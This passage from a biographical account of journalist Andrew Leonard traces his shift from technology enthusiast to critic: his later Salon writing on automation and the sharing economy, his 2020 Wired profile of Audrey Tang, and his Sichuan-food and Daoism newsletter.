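By then the blog's subject had changed. The blog is still labeled "a conversation about globalization" in the archive, but none of the 23 Leonard headlines on the archive's first page mentions China, India or biofuels. They are mostly about Washington, unemployment and the banks, and four contain the words "debt ceiling", the legal limit on what the US government may borrow. This was not entirely his choice. In his farewell essay, Leonard praised Salon's top editors for giving him freedom, except when they wanted three posts a day on the debt ceiling for weeks.

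### Back to technology

By 2013 Leonard was writing far more about large technology companies than about programmers. He wrote several times about the "sharing economy", the services that let people rent out their homes, cars or spare time through a website or an app. His Salon headlines on the subject include "Who owns the sharing economy?", "The sharing economy gets greedy" and, in 2014, "The sharing economy does not want to share your legal bills". He also wrote about the industry's culture in "Silicon Valley dreams of secession" and "Glasshole nation", whose title uses a nickname for people who wore Google's computerized glasses in public.

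After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, Leonard wrote several articles about it for Salon, including "Turnkey totalitarianism", "Privacy tools are a joke" and "Netflix, Facebook -- and the NSA: They're all in it together". He also wrote about projects that had grown out of the hacker culture he had once enjoyed covering, including "MIT's betrayal of hacker culture" and "Revenge, ego and the corruption of Wikipedia".

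Editors often write headlines, so these are better evidence of what he chose to write about than of what he argued. Not all of them are hostile. In the same period he published "The Chromecast future of TV is awesome", about Google's device for playing Internet video on a TV, and "No, smartphones are not destroying the culture". He may also have changed his mind about Facebook, since his 2013 headlines include "How Facebook could blow it", "Facebook is blowing it" and "Facebook is not blowing it".

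### Robots, jobs and the singularity

Leonard wrote at least two articles about automation in early 2014. *Google, Foxconn and our new robot overlords* (2014), from February, starts from a Wall Street Journal report that Google was quietly working on robotics with Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles Apple's products. Leonard joked that a science fiction writer would think of something more exotic, such as a Pentagon virus merging with Russian malware, or Facebook's News Feed becoming so complex that it brought on the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outruns human prediction or control. But he thought that "the more mundane path forward is always the more likely."

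Leonard took the partnership seriously because Google had been investing heavily in robotics and AI, and Foxconn had said for years that it wanted to replace people with robots. According to the Journal, Foxconn wanted to do this because it had more than a million workers in China, where wages were rising and labor disputes were common. An analyst added that its sales per employee were the lowest among companies of its kind. Making and selling the same goods with half the workers would double that figure, so Foxconn had a strong incentive to automate whether or not its robots were especially intelligent.

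Leonard therefore thought the big question was what robots would do to the labor market, not whether Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was "around the corner". He used the singularity only as a joke, which shows which danger he thought was closer but isn't an argument that the singularity could never happen.

Leonard returned to the subject in *A surprising new warning on robots and jobs* (Salon, March 31, 2014). The Economist had just published a special report on robots, including an article headlined "Job destruction by robots could outweigh creation". This alarmed Leonard mainly because The Economist usually trusted markets and rarely questioned innovation. If even its writers were worried, he thought, other people should be too. He admitted that they had hedged the article so heavily that "one can barely see the central thesis".

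A reluctant warning deserves extra attention, but this one is better evidence that opinion was shifting than that robots would destroy more jobs than they created. The Economist had said only that they "could". The Foxconn article makes the stronger case because it identifies a company with a reason to replace its workers and a partner that might help it do so.

### "Cheerleader to critic"

In his farewell essay, Leonard remembered telling everybody to get on board the train of technological change "before they were run over on the tracks". By September 2014 he was wondering when this change would lead to a better world. He wanted greater social justice and less income inequality, and he thought labor was being treated unfairly. Geek culture had once "fascinated and seduced" him, but now the arrogance of Silicon Valley repelled him.

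His articles partly bear out this account. In the Linux item of February 1999 he was clearly an enthusiast, making fun of earlier doubts and expecting nearly the whole industry to adopt Linux. But the item on Perens, a day later, shows that he was already uneasy about what companies would do to the movement. He liked programmers who shared their work and was wary of businesses that wanted to profit from it. Fifteen years later his complaints were still largely about businesses, so he had changed less than the phrase "switched sides" implies.

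The bigger change was that he wrote more about workers. His technology articles of 2013 and 2014 include "The scary new labormetrics of work" and "How workers took a bite out of Silicon Valley's wealth gap", as well as the two on robots. The essay doesn't explain where this interest came from. It probably came partly from How the World Works, where he had spent years writing about trade, housing and unemployment before he returned to technology.

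He did not want readers to conclude that he had turned against technology. He wrote that he still loved it and was excited by "new ways of doing things and the unlimited potential of the future." His feelings were also mixed in the Foxconn article, where he wrote of the two companies' work on robots, "Amazing things are bound to happen," and then added, "Or seriously troubling things."

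## Freelance work and the newsletter since 2014

After leaving Salon, Leonard kept writing about technology, as well as food, China and Daoism. By October 2015 he was writing features for San Francisco magazine, Men's Journal and Rolling Stone, according to the podcast notes *Andrew Leonard, Writer* (Cool Tools, 2015). (The notes also wrongly give 1995 as his first year at Salon, as the encyclopedias do.) His best-documented article since then is a long profile of Taiwan's digital minister for Wired in 2020. By that spring he also had a newsletter, which he was still writing in 2026.

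### The "sharing" economy

The biography on Platform.coop describes Leonard as "suspicious of the 'sharing' economy". The quotation marks around "sharing" seem to refer to a common complaint that people who drive strangers for money are selling a service, not sharing. The biography doesn't explain his suspicion, but he had recently written in his farewell essay that labor was getting a raw deal.

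A platform cooperative is a website or app that does the same job as a commercial one, such as matching passengers with drivers, but belongs to the people who work through it or use it. On an ordinary ride-hailing app, the company sets its own commission and can change the rules whenever it likes. In a drivers' cooperative, the drivers would vote on both and decide what to do with any profit. Such a cooperative is hard to start because passengers have little use for an app with few drivers, and the investors who pay for a commercial app's early losses expect to own part of it.

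Leonard's appearance on the site doesn't show that he thought cooperatives would work. His suspicion fits well with an interest in them, but someone can distrust Uber and still prefer a union or stricter laws.

### Taiwan's digital minister

On July 23, 2020, Wired published Leonard's *How Taiwan's unlikely Digital Minister hacked the pandemic*, a profile of Audrey Tang that again mentioned Uber. Tang, a programmer, had joined Taiwan's cabinet in 2016 at 35, younger than any minister before her. PDIS, her government office, reposted the full text.

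Leonard had lived in Taiwan in the 1980s, and his first article for Wired, in 1994, was about the island's success in making computer components. He mentioned both to Tang when he interviewed her on May 11, 2020. The transcript, Tang and Leonard (2020), also includes much that he left out of the profile.

The profile begins with a shortage of face masks in February 2020. Convenience stores limited each customer to three masks, but the chains couldn't check one another's sales. Tang told Leonard that people rode scooters from store to store and bought everything before anyone else woke up. Howard Wu, a software engineer, spent a morning building a website where shoppers could report which stores had masks. It marked those stores in green on a Google map and stores without masks in red. So many people used the map that Google's charges reached $26,000 by the second day, and Wu had to shut it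 down.

Tang showed the map to the premier and suggested rationing masks through pharmacies instead. Customers would swipe their national health insurance cards, and the insurer would publish each pharmacy's stock for programmers to use. Tang then put up a web page listing the programmers' applications. By May it had more than 140, including voice services for blind people.

Tang told Leonard that the insurer at first agreed to give outside programmers new figures only once an hour, and kept the live ones for its own website. Hour-old figures were useless to people looking for masks, so they all went to the official site and overwhelmed it. The insurer released its data every 30 seconds only after that happened. In the Wired profile, the government simply approves Tang's proposal, which makes officials look more trusting than they were.

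Leonard's story is better evidence that volunteers can build useful things very quickly when a government gives them good data than that the maps slowed the spread of Covid-19. Taiwan had recorded only 455 cases and seven deaths when he wrote, but he acknowledged that this success had many causes, and he did not show that the maps were one of them.

### What had gone wrong with the Internet

Tang interested Leonard partly because she still talked about the Internet as he had in the 1990s. He told her he had spent most of that decade profiling its pioneers and "really buying in" to their ideas about collective intelligence. He had expected the Internet to make people better at solving problems and to be "a progressive force for democracy". He now thought that in the United States it had let everyone seek their own truth and made the culture wars worse.

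These remarks go further than Leonard's 2014 farewell essay, in which he mainly criticized the technology industry and the economy. By 2020 he also blamed the Internet for damaging democracy. By his own recollection, he already had some doubts in the 1990s. When Wired editors asked him in about 1996 whether the Internet would defeat the Chinese Communist Party, he doubted it, with the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square still fresh in his mind. He was recalling this 24 years later, and it flatters him, but his time in Taiwan makes it believable.

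Tang's remedy for angry politics relied partly on design. Taiwan's government consulted the public with Pol.is, a program that shows people a statement and lets them agree or disagree but not reply. Tang argued that trolls mostly work by attacking whoever has spoken, so they lose interest when they can't answer anyone. The program looks for clusters of agreement, and Tang was content with "rough consensus", a result everybody could live with.

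A consultation of this kind produced proposals for regulating Uber, and Taiwan's legislature made them law. Uber found the rules too onerous and left, but later came back. Leonard reported this without giving his opinion of the rules.

### A chatbot for checking rumors

Leonard also described a chatbot in the profile. Cofacts, a group of volunteer fact-checkers, ran it on LINE, Taiwan's most popular messaging app. Anyone who received a suspicious message could forward it to the bot, which replied at once if the volunteers had already checked the claim. Leonard called this an "immune-system response" to disinformation.

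He had been more doubtful when he spoke to Tang. He told her it "boggles the mind" that 20 editors and a chatbot could scale to the whole population. Tang answered that other people had built on the volunteers' work. The antivirus company Trend Micro had made a bot that also checked images and videos, and Facebook was limiting the spread of posts that fact-checkers had marked false. Many ordinary users were also reporting suspicious messages.

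Leonard's doubt was reasonable, because a bot of this kind only speeds up the delivery of answers that people have already checked and written. More volunteers and companies would help with the checking, so Tang partly answered him, but she gave no figures for how much disinformation they caught. Leonard left the exchange out of the profile.

He also left out Tang's comparison of Taiwan's rivalry with China to a generative adversarial network, an AI method in which two programs improve by competing with each other. She gave the example of programmers, including herself, whose work on tools for evading China's censorship pushed China to make it more sophisticated. Kirkus Reviews had found much the same idea in Leonard's 1997 book, in which bots improved through conflict.

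### Whether other countries could copy Taiwan

Leonard also reported doubts about Tang. Kharis Templeman, a political scientist at Stanford, told him that Tang's appointment was mostly symbolic and that she would not have had the job if the government hadn't already been fairly open to working with outside groups. Mei-chun Lee, an anthropology student who belonged to Taiwan's main network of volunteer programmers, said some members wished Tang would give orders. Critics also thought Tang had opened too little of the government's work to public scrutiny.

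Leonard was pessimistic about his own country. He wrote that the idea of software fixing America's culture wars "seems ludicrous", and asked what use a mask map would be where people's politics could decide whether they wore a mask. He ended by suggesting that other countries might simply need to "Be more like Audrey". The suggestion is charming, but it doesn't explain how a country with little trust could build more.

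Tang had given Leonard a better answer, which was that her approach almost never works at the federal level because people whose lives are very different can't easily discuss the same experience. In a small community, she said, people can usually learn to see every side of a question. Leonard quoted her advice to "start small" but not her reasons.

### The Cleaver and the Butterfly

During the interview, Leonard told Tang that he probably wouldn't have much space for Daoism in Wired, though the profile includes two passages from the Dao De Jing, the best-known Daoist classic. By then he had what he called "my own little newsletter", about Sichuan food, globalization and Daoism, so he must have started it by May 2020. The newsletter may have led him to Tang, since he mentioned it while explaining that he had begun writing about Taiwan because the island was handling Covid-19 so well.

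His interest in these subjects is much older. He first ate Sichuan food in Taiwan. *The Web is an amazing thing, part 3486* (2003), by Scott Rosenberg, his former editor at Salon, describes a dinner at which Leonard served duck stuffed with Sichuan peppercorns. On the Cool Tools podcast in 2015, Leonard recommended a wok spatula and the Dao De Jing, which he owned in seven translations. He thought owning that many fit the book's first line, "The way that can be spoken is not the true way."

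The newsletter's title probably comes from another Daoist classic, the Zhuangzi. One of its stories is about a cook who cuts up oxen so skillfully that his blade never gets dull, and another is about a man who dreams he is a butterfly.

In his profile for *The Cleaver and the Butterfly* on Reletter, a newsletter directory, Leonard calls himself "a recovering technology journalist". He says he is using Sichuan food to explain the world, and jokes that he isn't sure whether the result will be a book or just the newsletter. His farewell essay didn't give the subject of the book he was leaving Salon to write, so it's unclear whether this is the same one.

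Reletter counts 126 issues of Leonard's newsletter, *The Cleaver and the Butterfly*, and lists it as weekly, but it has recently been closer to monthly. Its archive has 12 posts from March 24, 2025, to February 15, 2026. In "Sichuan Pepper Tariff Trouble", from April 2025, Leonard combined food with trade, one of his main subjects at Salon.

### Robots and Sichuan food

On May 4, 2025, Leonard published the post "Robot Invaders Are Coming For Your Sichuan Food". In the subtitle he asked what could be spicier than the "industrial production" of Sichuan cuisine. The quotation marks are his, so he may have been quoting a company or an official. It is the only one of the 12 posts with robots in its title or subtitle, and none has AI or chatbots in either.

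The phrase "robot invaders" is a joke, though it also sounds hostile, and readers can infer little about his opinion from it. Salon ran his 2014 article on Foxconn under a headline about "our new robot overlords", but he set aside the idea of a robot takeover and worried about jobs. A post about robots and Sichuan food could be about cooks losing work or whether the food tastes good.

Leonard evidently enjoyed both old tools and new ones. He told the Cool Tools podcast that cooking with a wok spatula felt like "doing something that people have been doing for millennia". On the same podcast he recommended a GPS bicycle computer that measures how far and how steeply a cyclist has climbed.

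### Immortality and video games

In June 2025 Leonard began a series called "Climbing Mount Emei", after a sacred mountain in Sichuan. The sixth part, *The Name of the Game is Self-Cultivation*, came out on February 15, 2026. It is about self-cultivation, the Daoist use of breathing exercises, diet, meditation and elixirs to escape old age and death. He also writes at length about digital technology in it, but does not discuss AI.

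Leonard had spent a year reading *The Knight-Errants of the Shu Mountains*, a 5,000-page Chinese fantasy novel from the 1930s in which heroes and villains pursue immortality. Its author, Li Shoumin, never finished it, because the Communists banned fantasy after they took power in 1949. Most of the story takes place in Sichuan, so Leonard could call the reading research, but he also wanted to get away from the Internet and the news.

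Then he read an article by Zhange Ni, a professor of religion at Virginia Tech. Ni described a hugely successful online novel of 2006 and 2007 as largely a rewrite of Li's book, set in the present. Countless other writers had imitated it. Li's book, Leonard's escape from digital life, was one of the sources of China's online fiction business, which had 638 million readers and $6.9 billion in revenue in 2024.

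Writers for Qidian, the site at the center of this business, publish their novels in installments. Readers comment on individual lines and often demand plot changes, and writers who want to succeed must pay close attention. Leonard calls the result a huge laboratory for finding out what readers want. The process resembles his attempt to write a book on free software in public at Salon. But he wanted readers to help him get the history right, while Qidian's writers have to keep producing whatever their readers enjoy.

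Many of these novels take place inside video games, and some games borrow from the novels. In one novel, a priest gets pulled into a game on his phone and still has his magic powers when he comes home. Leonard thinks self-cultivation and games have the same appeal, because both promise that practice will turn a weak person into a powerful one. He quotes Eric Hayot, a literature professor at Penn State, who argues that games offer an equality missing from real life. In a game, Hayot says, everyone has the same chance of success, so players can blame only themselves when they fail.

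Leonard also guesses that many of the 638 million readers are among China's 723 million gamers. He is almost certainly right, because the two figures add up to nearly the whole population of China. Without a large overlap, almost everyone in the country, including babies, would have to be a reader or a gamer.

It is harder to explain why the hero of the novel that started the craze keeps murdering his rivals and stealing their magic tools. Ni reads this as satire of a fiercely competitive society, and the pressure on the writers themselves gives her reading some support. But if Leonard is right about the appeal of these stories, readers may simply enjoy watching a powerless person win by any means. Leonard put the question off and ended with another fantasy series he was reading, about Dungeon Crawler Carl, a prisoner in a game who is "very, very much into self-cultivation."
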